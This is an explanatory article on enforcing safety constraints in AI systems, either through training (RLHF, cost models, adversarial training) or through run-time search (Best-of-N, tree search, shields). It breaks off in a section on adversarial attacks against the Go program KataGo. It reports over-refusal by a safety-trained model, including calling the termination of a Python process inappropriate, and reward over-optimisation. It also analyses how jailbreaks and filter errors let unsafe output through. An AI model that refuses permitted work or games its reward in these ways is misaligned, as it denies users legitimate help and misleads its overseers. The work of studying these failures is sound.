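# Enforcing safety constraints during test-time search or in trained policy weights

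## Two places to put a safety constraint

A household robot can knock a glass off a table, and a chatbot can explain how to make a poison. Developers can put a constraint against such harms in two places in an AI system. They can train the system until its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, make harmful output unlikely. Or they can leave the weights alone and add a search procedure that runs when the system is used, generating several candidate actions or answers and discarding those that violate the constraint. Planners and game-playing programs have long used this kind of search, and language models now use it too.

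Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Context Injection*, distinguish training-time from inference-time alignment by whether the model's parameters change. Training-time alignment replaces the parameters with safer ones and then runs the model as usual, while inference-time alignment keeps the parameters and controls the model's inputs or outputs. A survey, *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), describes the approaches as complementary. Training sets a model's default behaviour everywhere, while a run-time control can follow a policy that changed after release or a rule that applies in only one jurisdiction. The survey also states that run-time control cannot replace a sound model, because guardrails remain open to jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers craft to get round a system's safety measures.

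Both approaches start with a policy, the trained model that proposes actions or text. A policy π gives each action *a* a probability in each state *s*, written π(*a* | *s*). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) applies this definition to language models, with the prompt *x* as the state and the completion *y* as the action. Because the policy spreads probability over many possible answers, the same model can refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. Training moves probability from some answers to others, while search samples several answers from the policy and keeps one.

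### Training the limit into the weights

The usual method is preference fine-tuning. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a score *r*(*x*, *y*). Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and reward, then changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely:

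$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term, weighted by β, penalises the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Developers include it because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and optimising heavily against it produces answers that score well but aren't good.

If the people making the comparisons mark down harmful answers, some safety enters the weights this way. But a single score then has to reflect both helpfulness and harm, so a thorough but dangerous answer can outscore a safe but thin one. One remedy is a separate cost model, which scores only how harmful an answer is. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the training loss, which has two parts. The first uses pairs of answers and pushes the cost of the more harmful one above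 the cost of the other. The second uses single answers labelled safe or unsafe, and pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. The resulting score ranks answers by harm, and zero marks the border between safe and unsafe. *Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced this split between reward and cost, and trains the policy to maximise reward while keeping expected cost under a limit.

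Adversarial training goes after the inputs instead. It is a contest between an attacker, who rewrites a harmful request *x* into a version *x̃* that gets past the model's safety training, and a training step that repairs the model on the attacks that worked:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{A}(x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})}\,[h(x,y)]\Big]$$

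Here *h* is 1 when the answer helps with the harmful request and 0 when it does not, and 𝒜(*x*) is the set of rewrites open to the attacker. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, identify a weakness in the usual repair, which trains the model to give a stock refusal to each attacked prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so this training directly teaches it only how to continue the openings of that refusal. The model can then refuse almost always when it starts an answer from the beginning, but still fail to refuse once the answer contains a few compliant words. Their method lets the model answer the attacked prompt and, if the answer is harmful, trains it at every token towards what the same model would have written next after the original, undisguised request, which it normally refuses.

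On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, training reduced the share of 100 harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded from 100% to 14%. Over the same training, the model's compliance with 250 safe prompts, many of which merely sound dangerous, fell from 84% to 31%. For instance, the trained model called it inappropriate to terminate a Python process before giving the commands to do so. Training that makes harmful answers less likely can evidently make similar but harmless answers less likely too. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also caution that zero successes mean only that their attacks found nothing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that attackers consistently develop new attacks that work on the best models.

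### Searching when the system runs

Test-time search leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It proposes candidates, scores them, and selects one. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, calls the model that generates candidates the proposer and the model that scores them the verifier. Search methods differ mainly in when they score candidates.

In this example, a user asks a chatbot how to clear a blocked drain, and every possible answer has two steps. The scores below are invented. The last answer is dangerous because some drain cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed, but it earns the highest reward because it sounds thorough.

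| Answer | Reward *r* | Cost *c* | *r* − *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a plunger, then pour hot water | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Use a plunger, then clean the trap by hand | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Pour in drain cleaner, then rinse | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Pour in drain cleaner, then add a different cleaner | 9 | 8 | 1 |

Best-of-N scores answers only after they are complete. The policy samples N of them, the verifier scores each, and the system returns the top one. Suppose N is 3 and the policy produces every answer except the one about the trap. The mixed cleaners win with 9 if the answers are ranked by reward alone, and the rinse wins with 5 if they are ranked by *r* − *c*. The answer about the trap would have won the second ranking with 6, but the system can't return an answer the policy didn't sample.

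Beam search scores partial answers as they are generated. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) describes a version in which the policy writes several first steps, the verifier keeps the best of them, the policy writes several continuations of each survivor, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends. With two first steps and room for one survivor, the verifier has to compare "use a plunger" with "pour in drain cleaner" before either answer is complete. This requires a critic, a model trained to predict the future reward or cost of an unfinished plan or answer. Suppose the critic predicts the average score of the possible endings. The plunger gets (4 + 6) / 2 = 5 and the cleaner gets (5 + 1) / 2 = 3, so the search drops the cleaner, extends the plunger both ways and returns the trap answer, which scores 6. If the critic had wrongly given the plunger a 2, the search would have eliminated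 the best answer at the first step.

Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, is less final. It grows a tree of possible continuations through many short trials, each of which, as *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) sets out, has four phases. Selection walks down the existing tree to a promising point. Expansion adds one new step there. Simulation plays on from that step, in the classical version at random, until it reaches an end and a score. Backpropagation adds the score to the record of every step on the path. For the selection phase, *Amplifying Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Focusing on the Unknown* (2024) gives the standard formula, known as UCT:

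$$\mathrm{UCT} = \frac{W}{N_c} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_p}{N_c}}$$

*W* is a step's total score, *N_c* is the number of trials that went through it, and *N_p* is the number that went through its parent. The first term is larger for steps that have done well on average, and the second is larger for steps with few trials. The constant *C*, commonly √2, sets the balance between the two terms.

With the drain scores divided by ten, the first trial might add the plunger, end at random in hot water and score 0.4. The second adds the cleaner, ends in a rinse and scores 0.5. Both steps now have one trial and an equal bonus of 1.18, so the third trial goes to the cleaner, which leads by 1.68 to 1.58. It adds the second cleaner and scores 0.1, which lowers the cleaner's average to 0.3. The plunger now leads by 1.88 to 1.35, so the fourth trial goes there. It adds the trap and scores 0.6, which raises the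 plunger's average to 0.5. These later trials correct the early impression that the cleaner was better, and the fifth trial returns to the plunger.

Random play-outs work poorly when there are many possible endings and most are nonsense. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of MCTS with neural networks, therefore lists evaluation as the third phase, in which the search estimates the value of a new step. In neural versions, a trained critic can supply that estimate. The search can apply a safety limit in the score, as it did here with *r* − *c*, or at expansion, by using a critic to block steps whose predicted cost is too high.

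### Budgets, prices and filters

Subtracting cost from reward point for point was an arbitrary choice. The theory behind a better one is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward for each action. A CMDP adds a cost for each action and a budget for the total. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing the constraint, of which one of the most popular is

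$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \xi$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less and ξ is the budget. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, each sum has one term.

A constraint is awkward to optimise directly, so the standard method turns it into a price. Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023), in *C-MCTS*, define the penalised reward as *r* − λ*c* and solve

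$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big[V_R^{\pi}-\lambda\,(V_C^{\pi}-\hat c)\big]$$

with *V_R* and *V_C* the expected totals of reward and cost and *ĉ* the budget. The weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. It rises while expected cost exceeds the budget and falls, though never below zero, while there is room to spare. In the drain example, the mixed cleaners win for any λ below 1/3, the rinse wins between 1/3 and 1/2, and the trap wins above 1/2. A small error in the price can thus change which answer comes out on top.

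The same penalised reward can be used in training and in search. Reinforcement learning can maximise it by changing the weights, and Best-of-N can use it to rank finished answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses it with Best-of-N after fixing λ on a small set of prompts. Another survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), describes training and search as two optimizers for one objective.

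The formula above limits the average cost, so individual runs can exceed the budget. If the budget is 1, a policy with a cost of 0 in 99 runs and 100 in the hundredth meets it exactly. In language models, safe answers get negative costs, which can offset the cost of a harmful answer: nine answers at −1 and one at +9 average zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit.

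A stricter version requires the total to stay within budget in every run, or with probability 1:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\Big]=1$$

The policy with one disastrous run in a hundred fails this test. The two readings are related, though, because the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe states in it, a bound that Wachi and colleagues use in their proofs. So if a policy averages 0.01 unsafe states per run, at least 99% of its runs have none. This makes a limit on the average more useful for rare, grave events than it first appears, provided that the cost counts events and is never negative.

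A safety filter is a classifier that accepts or rejects each output, with no budget and no trade-off against reward. This makes it easy to add to an existing system, but a filter that judges outputs one at a time misses safety costs that accumulate across steps. For example, ten steps with a safety cost of 0.3 each all pass a per-step limit of 0.5, but they add up to 3, which exceeds a total budget of 1.

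### When the filter makes mistakes

A few systems can check a limit almost directly. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) reports on robots whose policies turn images and instructions into movements, and whose filter had access to an exact simulator. Safety rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across all eight pairings of policy and benchmark, though the filter also made up to seven safe episodes unsafe in each pairing. Nobody has an exact simulator for the consequences of text. Most search methods represent the constraint with another trained model, such as a cost model, critic or filter, whose errors matter as much as the policy's.

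Some arithmetic makes this concrete. Suppose a policy gives unsafe answers with probability *p*, and the system samples answers until a filter accepts one. The filter wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe answers and wrongly rejects 2% of safe ones. At *p* = 10%, a thousand samples contain 100 unsafe answers and 900 safe ones. The filter lets through 5 of the unsafe and 882 of the safe, so 5 of 887 accepted answers are unsafe, or about 0.6%, and the system needs 1.13 samples for each answer it returns. In general:

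$$\text{unsafe share of accepted answers}=\frac{0.05\,p}{0.05\,p+0.98\,(1-p)}$$

The denominator is the chance that a sample passes, and its inverse is the number of samples per accepted answer.

| Unsafe answers from the policy | Unsafe share after the filter | Samples per accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 1.13 |
| 50% | 4.9% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 31% | 7 |
| 99% | 83% | 17 |

The filter has the same error rates in every row, so it always divides the odds of unsafe against safe answers by the same factor, 0.98 / 0.05, or about 20. That is ample for a policy that rarely gives unsafe answers. But if 90% of a policy's answers are unsafe, almost one in three accepted answers will be too. Reducing that to the 0.6% in the first row would require a filter that wrongly accepts only about one in 1,600 unsafe answers.

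Retrying does not help, because every accepted answer carries the same risk. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this point in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* about programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. Resampling cannot lower the probability that a wrong program passes, so accuracy has a ceiling no matter how much compute is used.

The table assumes that the filter's error rates stay fixed while *p* changes, but measured error rates vary with the input. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) found that one filter, LR-Guard, wrongly flagged 4.00% of safe prompts on one test set and 9.05% on another. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), the rate for Llama Guard, a widely used filter, was 2.68% when it checked what a robot agent perceived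 and 18.39% when it checked what the agent planned. Wrong rejections on that scale mainly increase the number of samples needed. With a rate of 18.39% instead of 2%, the first row of the table would need 1.35 samples, and the unsafe share would rise only from 0.6% to 0.7%. Wrong acceptances raise the unsafe share much more. If they rose from 5% to 20%, it would go from 0.6% to 2.2% in the first row and from 31% to 65% in the third.

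The two models will probably fail together. Stroebl and colleagues found a strong correlation between a model's ability and how often its wrong programs pass the tests, with weaker models' wrong programs passing more often. If the same holds for safety, the table understates the risk in its lower rows, because a policy that produces more unsafe answers would also get a larger share of them past the filter. A jailbreak could have this effect on a single prompt by both raising *p* and disguising the answer from the filter.

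Any system that enforces a limit by search raises three questions. The first is how much compute it needs. The same filter needs about one sample or seven depending on the policy behind it, and tree search may call its models many times for one answer. The second is how it behaves under distribution shift, when the inputs or the environment differ from those in training and both the policy and the model checking it may be wrong. The third is whether selection corrects the policy's unsafe tendencies or amplifies them. A filter alone lowers the unsafe share of answers as long as it accepts safe answers more readily than unsafe ones, but ranking the accepted answers by reward can raise that share again, as Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*.

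## Tree search that prunes unsafe plans in simulated worlds

Researchers who build a grid world or a simple game know all its rules, so they can work out in advance which actions lead to harm and count every violation afterwards. Nobody can do this for a chatbot. These simulated worlds therefore show most clearly what safety guarantees search can provide and what assumptions those guarantees depend on.

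### Shields

The strictest method is a shield, a set of rules that removes any action after which a violation might become unavoidable. An algorithm derives the rules from a model of the environment before the system runs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the inlet valve is open. The controller must never let the tank overflow or run dry, and it must keep the valve in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and none could flow out. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

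The algorithm finds such limits by treating control as a game against the environment. In each turn, the environment can make any move that the model allows, however unlikely, and the controller responds. The algorithm computes the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if every state it could lead to lies in that region. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the algorithm produced a shield in less than a second.

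The model can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but the guarantee holds only if it covers every behaviour possible in the real environment. For example, if the real inlet sometimes delivered 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the room. The algorithm counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, so the shield gives no protection in those cases.

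A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the policy's choice when that choice is unsafe. Replacement works even with a policy whose weights are fixed, but it doesn't make the policy itself safe. If the policy is credited with the reward that the replacement action earned, training doesn't discourage it from proposing unsafe actions. Penalizing unsafe proposals does discourage them, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still make some. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. In their driving task, an unshielded car penalized for each crash was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed.

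Robots often don't know exactly where they are, so a planner works with a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the robot might be in. The formal model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, added shields to a version of MCTS that represents the belief by a set of sampled states, known as particles. The safety constraint is that the probability of reaching an unsafe state must be zero. In one example, a robot on a slippery floor moves one square with probability 0.8 and slides two squares with probability 0.2. It may be in the second or third square of a row that has an obstacle in the fifth. The shield forbids moving towards the obstacle, because the robot could slide into it from the third square.

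Sheng and colleagues tested two ways of applying the shield. One removes unsafe actions only from the robot's current choice, while the other removes them throughout the futures that the planner simulates. Over ten runs per task, the unshielded planner entered unsafe states in all nine tasks, and the shielded planners never did. But the returns differed greatly. In the largest refuelling task, where the robot must not run out of battery, the unshielded planner entered an average of 192 unsafe states per run and earned a return of −199. Shielding only the current choice eliminated the unsafe states but earned −248, while shielding the simulated futures earned 934. A planner that simulates unsafe futures can favour an action because it leads to a route that the shield will later block.

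In that task the shield also shortened a planning step from 1.54 to 0.62 seconds, because the planner no longer simulated the pruned branches. Computing the shield beforehand took longer, and in three of the nine tasks the algorithm could not compute a winning region for the whole world within the one-hour limit. Splitting the world into parts and computing a region for each worked in all nine tasks, although a shield built this way can forbid some safe routes. Under partial observability, the safety guarantee also depends on the particles, because the shield cannot react to an unsafe position that none of them represents. Sheng and colleagues started with 10,000 particles and argue that a large enough set preserves safety.

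*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) concerns limits on the probability of a violation. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shielding with a learned model, whereas earlier shields needed the model in advance.

### Setting the price of cost during the search

Many useful tasks carry some unavoidable risk, so a shield that demands zero risk would forbid them. Setting a limit on expected cost instead, as in a constrained Markov decision process, allows some risk, but the planner then has to estimate that cost from its simulations. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, explain that the planner should not simply block every branch whose average simulated cost exceeds the limit. Those averages are noisy, so the search can discard a good plan because its cost was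 overestimated.

Their method, cost-constrained Monte Carlo planning or CC-MCP, instead puts a price on cost and adjusts it as the search goes on. For each action the tree keeps an average reward *Q_R* and an average cost *Q_C*. Each simulation follows the actions with the highest *Q_R* − λ*Q_C*, plus the usual bonus for rarely tried actions. The planner then updates the price at the root of the tree, which represents the present situation:

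$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,\big[\,Q_C(\text{root},a)-\hat c\,\big]$$

Here *a* is an action that the current averages favour, *ĉ* is the budget and α is a step size. With a budget of 1, an estimated cost of 1.4 and a step size of 0.5, λ rises by 0.2, so costly actions score lower in the next simulation. If two actions score equally well, the planner can choose between them at random. If one costs 0 and the other 2, picking each half the time gives an average cost of 1, which exactly meets the budget.

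Lee and colleagues prove that λ approaches its best value as the number of simulations grows without limit. A real planner stops much earlier, when λ may still be wrong. By then the search has also tried unsafe actions, and its averages still include their results. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) identifies this averaging as a flaw of methods that rely on a multiplier.

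Suppose a robot that crosses a bridge must then choose between a safe action worth 4 and an unsafe one worth 9, after the penalty at the current λ, and the search has tried them 60 and 40 times. The search then values the bridge at 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6 and prefers it to a detour worth 5, even though a robot that stays safe will get only 4 after crossing. Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner deletes the unsafe action and removes its 40 trials from every average above it in the tree, which lowers the bridge's value to 4 and makes the detour the better choice. Whenever the search stops, its tree contains only actions that have passed the safety check. This check requires the robot's probability of being safe to meet a chosen threshold at every belief in the tree, so it covers only the situations the search has sampled.

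A single λ also represents only one trade-off between reward and cost. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) keeps a range of trade-offs at every node as a Pareto curve, which gives the highest reward found for each level of expected cost. Suppose the curve runs from a plan with cost 0 and reward 2 to a plan with cost 2 and reward 8. With a budget of 0.5, the planner picks the second plan a quarter of the time, for an expected reward of 3.5.

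The planner must also update the budget after each step, which is easy to get wrong when outcomes depend on chance. For example, a bet with even odds that costs 1 if the agent loses has an expected cost of 0.5, so it uses up a budget of 0.5 even if the agent wins. An agent that kept its budget after a win and bet again would have an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Kurečka and colleagues found that RAMCP, an earlier planner, sometimes let its budget grow until it no longer enforced the limit. Another planner, CC-MCP, could set a budget that no available plan could meet.

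Their largest test simulates traffic in Manhattan, where a vehicle earns 1 for each maintenance request it fulfils and incurs a cost of 0.1 for each accepted request it doesn't reach in time. Threshold UCT kept its average cost within the budget in about 74% of the settings and, according to a statistical test, within 0.05 of the budget in all of them. CC-MCP met the budget more often by refusing almost every request, but it earned as little as a tenth of the reward. Threshold UCT's curves take longer to update than CC-MCP's single penalty weight. On one set of small grids, Threshold UCT ran 324 simulations per step in the time CC-MCP took to run 954.

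### Pruning with trained critics

CC-MCP estimates cost with the same simulator it plans with. That simulator has to be fast, so it is often inaccurate. C-MCTS, a method by Parthasarathy and colleagues, instead trains critics to estimate cost before the system runs, using a slower and more accurate simulator where violations harm nobody. It then uses those critics to prune the search tree when the system runs.

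The critics must learn from runs on both sides of the cost limit, so the planner runs in the accurate simulator with the penalised reward *r* − λ*c* and adjusts λ between rounds. The different values of λ produce some runs well over the limit, some well under it and many close to it. Each critic is a neural network trained to predict the cost of the next step plus its own discounted prediction for the step after that. These targets vary less than the whole-simulation cost totals that CC-MCP uses. Training repeats until the planner stays within the limit in the accurate simulator.

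When the system runs, selection, simulation and backpropagation work as in ordinary MCTS. Pruning happens at expansion, when the search has reached a leaf after *t* steps and has to decide which actions to add:

1. Every critic predicts the future cost of each action, and the planner computes the mean and the standard deviation of the predictions.
2. If the standard deviation for an action exceeds a threshold σ_max, the planner ignores the predictions for that action.
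3. For the remaining actions, the planner adds the predicted cost to the cost of the path so far. It marks an action as unsafe if the total exceeds the budget:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{i}c(s_i,a_i)\;+\;\gamma^{t}\,\hat Q(s_t,a)\;>\;\hat c$$

4. The planner adds every action that it has not marked as unsafe.

The planner never applies the cost test to actions on which the critics disagree, so it can't mark them as unsafe and they stay in the tree.

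Rocksample, the main test world, illustrates this. A rover crosses a grid of good and bad rocks, earning 10 for each good rock and for leaving on the right, and losing 10 for each bad rock. It can check a rock with a sensor that is perfect at close range and little better than a coin toss from far away. Each reading costs 1, the discount γ is 0.95 and the budget is 1. Suppose the search has reached step 12 on a path with one reading at step 10, which has a discounted cost of 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. The predictions in this table are invented.

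| Action | Mean predicted cost | Standard deviation | Total | σ_max = 0.1 | σ_max = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.76 | keep | keep |
| Check a nearby rock | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.14 | prune | prune |
| Check a distant rock | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.25 | keep | prune |
| Check a rock in an unfamiliar layout | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.36 | keep | keep |

With the lower threshold, the planner keeps the distant rock even though the predicted total is over the budget. The unfamiliar layout has the highest predicted cost, but the planner keeps the option of checking a rock there under both thresholds.

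Parthasarathy and colleagues tested both thresholds on a 7 × 7 grid with eight rocks, averaging the results over 100 runs. At 0.1, the planner discarded most of the critics' predictions and its cost exceeded the budget. At 0.5, it stayed within the budget and had far fewer violations. Using fewer predictions made the system less safe because the planner does not prune an action when it discards the prediction about it. Critics tend to disagree on inputs unlike their training data, so this rule disables pruning under distribution shift, when it is most needed. A planner could instead prune every action on which the critics disagree, but that might leave it with no available actions in unfamiliar surroundings.

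With the threshold at 0.5, C-MCTS earned more reward than CC-MCP on all three main grid sizes and had fewer violations, even though its average cost was closer to the limit. Parthasarathy and colleagues also tested ordinary MCTS with the best fixed λ. This version earned high rewards and kept its average cost near the limit, but many individual runs exceeded the limit, as expected with a penalty that controls only the average.

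C-MCTS also needed far fewer simulations to reach a given reward:

| Grid | C-MCTS: simulations | C-MCTS: reward | CC-MCP: simulations | CC-MCP: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 7 rocks | 1,024 | 13.93 | 1,048,576 | 13.72 |
| 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 1,024 | 11.0 | 1,048,576 | 9.83 |
| 11 × 11, 11 rocks | 1,024 | 7.14 | 1,048,576 | 5.26 |

The thousandfold difference overstates the saving in compute, because each expansion in C-MCTS also runs the critics and the table leaves out their training. Parthasarathy and colleagues did not compare running times because they wrote C-MCTS in Python, while CC-MCP was in C++, a much faster language. The results still show that a developer can do much of the safety estimation once, before deployment, instead of at every decision.

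### When the planner's model is wrong

In a second test world, Safe Gridworld, the planner's model is deliberately wrong. An agent has to cross an 8 × 8 grid from the bottom left to the top right without entering any unsafe square, so its cost budget is zero. In eight squares at the top, wind pushes the agent down one square with probability 0.3. The simulator used for planning has no wind, while the one used to train the critics has wind with probability 0.25.

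CC-MCP planned with 1,048,576 simulations but on some runs still sent the agent along the top, where the wind blew it into unsafe squares. More search could not help because none of its simulations included the wind. C-MCTS used 512 simulations, kept the agent in the two right-hand columns, and had no violations in 100 runs.

The design favours C-MCTS, however, because its critics were trained with wind, while CC-MCP had no information about it. The critics' error about the wind, 0.25 instead of 0.3, hardly mattered because, with a budget of zero, any wind that can push the agent into an unsafe square rules out the top route. The experiment therefore shows that critics can supply a fact missing from the planner's model, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the critics' training was wrong too.

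Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that training gradually removes the critics' dangerous errors, which are underestimates of an action's cost. If the critics overestimate the cost, the planner prunes a safe branch and loses some reward. If they underestimate it, the planner follows the unsafe branch in the accurate simulator. The violation then enters the training data, and the next critics predict a higher cost. This process can only correct errors that show up in the training simulator.

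Parthasarathy and colleagues tested the remaining gap by giving the training simulator a better sensor than the real rover had. The simulated sensor's accuracy was off by at most 11.7% in one version and 32.5% in the other. The rover was safer with the smaller error. They attribute the violations at 32.5% to critics that had learned to rely too much on the sensor. Presumably one reading was often enough in the simulator, while the real rover needed more and so exceeded its budget. The critics can all share such a mistake because they learn from the same simulator. If they do, they agree with one another, and the disagreement threshold doesn't detect the mistake.

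### Limiting the worst outcomes

C-MCTS and CC-MCP both use expected cost, which can hide a rare disaster. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) instead limits the average cost of the worst outcomes, known as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). The earlier example policy, with one disastrous run in a hundred, had an average cost of 1, but its average over the worst 5% of runs is 20. The paper's planner, CVaR-MCTS, adjusts a multiplier based on the gap between the estimated tail cost and the remaining budget.

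The guarantee requires a great deal of search, because few simulations end in the tail. For a single constraint, Zhang and colleagues prove that the true tail cost exceeds the budget by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the estimated tail cost is within the budget and the search has visited each node inside the tree at least *N* times, where

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{4\,\ln(2/\delta)}{(1-\alpha)^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

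and 1 − α is the size of the tail. For a tail of 5%, an ε of 0.1 and a confidence of 95%, *N* is about 590,000. Sheng and colleagues' planner, by comparison, ran 40,000 simulations per step for its whole tree. Zhang and colleagues report better safety and rewards than earlier methods in simulated environments, but at practical search sizes the theorem offers little assurance.

A second version, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin to the estimated tail cost to allow for errors in a learned model of the environment. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N* as the search returns to a state, which suits errors caused by too little data. With an error like the missing wind, however, repeated visits would shrink the margin without correcting the mistake. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) instead makes the objective itself sensitive to risk, with no separate cost budget.

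### Search compared with the policy it trains

Few of these studies test whether a trained policy could meet the same limit without search. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for a system that limits the probability of failure. The system's neural network proposes actions and predicts both the return and the probability of failure. Training alternates between running tree search with the current network and teaching the network to imitate the search and predict its results.

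During the search, the planner combines the probability *p* of failing now with the predicted probability *p′* of failing later, using the basic formula *p* + (1 − *p*)*p′*. A risk of 2% now and 5% later gives 6.9%. The planner then looks for the best action whose estimated risk is within a limit. A fixed limit would rule out every action if they all looked too risky, so ConstrainedZero raises the limit when an action's estimated risk is above it and lowers it when the estimate is below. The limit never falls below the target, and at least one action always qualifies.

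Moss and colleagues tested the system on a task in which an agent must locate itself before stopping, on aircraft collision avoidance, and on underground carbon dioxide storage. Each cell gives the failure rate over 100 runs, followed by the average return.

| Version | Locating (target 1%) | Aircraft (target 1%) | Carbon storage (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1%, 13.07 | 0%, −0.74 | 5%, 2.62 |
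| Trained policy without search | 1%, 12.88 | 0%, −0.86 | 6%, 2.45 |
| Search without the trained network | 1%, 1.86 | 32%, 0.00 | 100%, 6.87 |
| Full system with a fixed limit | 66%, 27.47 | 3%, −1.00 | 69%, 6.18 |

The fixed limit is stricter, yet it produced many more failures. The selection rule may explain why. It multiplies an action's score by 1 if the action is within the limit and by 0 if it is not. When no action qualifies, every score is zero and the choice no longer depends on risk. Relaxing the limit a little lets the search still compare actions by how dangerous they are.

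The trained policy was almost as safe without search as with it. The difference in carbon storage, 5% against 6%, is well within the margin of error, and search clearly improved only one of the three returns, the one for aircraft. Search without the network failed in every carbon storage run. In these tasks, search mattered most during training, when it produced the examples the policy learned from, and added little afterward.

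The policy learned its caution by imitating a constrained search, so the two methods are not independent. Moss and colleagues also compared ConstrainedZero with BetaZero, an otherwise similar system that learns from a penalty for failure instead of a separate limit. On the locating task, they had to try penalties from 10 to 1,000 to find a good balance between safety and return, and ConstrainedZero still achieved a better one.

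Both comparisons used the same simulated environments for training and testing. Moss and colleagues suggest that search lets the system plan with information the network may not have seen, which would matter most after the environment changes. But the search relies on the network's failure estimates, and Zhitnikov and Indelman object that the size of the error in those estimates is unknown when real data differ from the simulation. If the network is wrong about a new situation, the planner can correct it only by simulating far enough ahead to reach the failure.

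## Go programs: does more search repair a flaw in the network?

Go programs are a good test of what search can do, even though they aim only to win and enforce no safety rule. Researchers found a flaw in the trained weights of a very strong program, then measured how often the program still lost as they increased its search from one simulation per move to ten million.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the whole group. The flaw is in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of the experiments.

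### How a wrong evaluation spreads through the tree

Given a position, KataGo's neural network produces a policy for the next move and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. It learned both by playing against itself. During a game, KataGo combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Each trial of the search, called a visit, follows the tree to a new position and uses the network's value in place of a random play-out. The number of visits per move measures how much KataGo searches. With one visit, it plays directly from its policy.

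Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out the rule for the walk. When it is KataGo's turn in position *x*, the walk moves to the next position *c* with the highest

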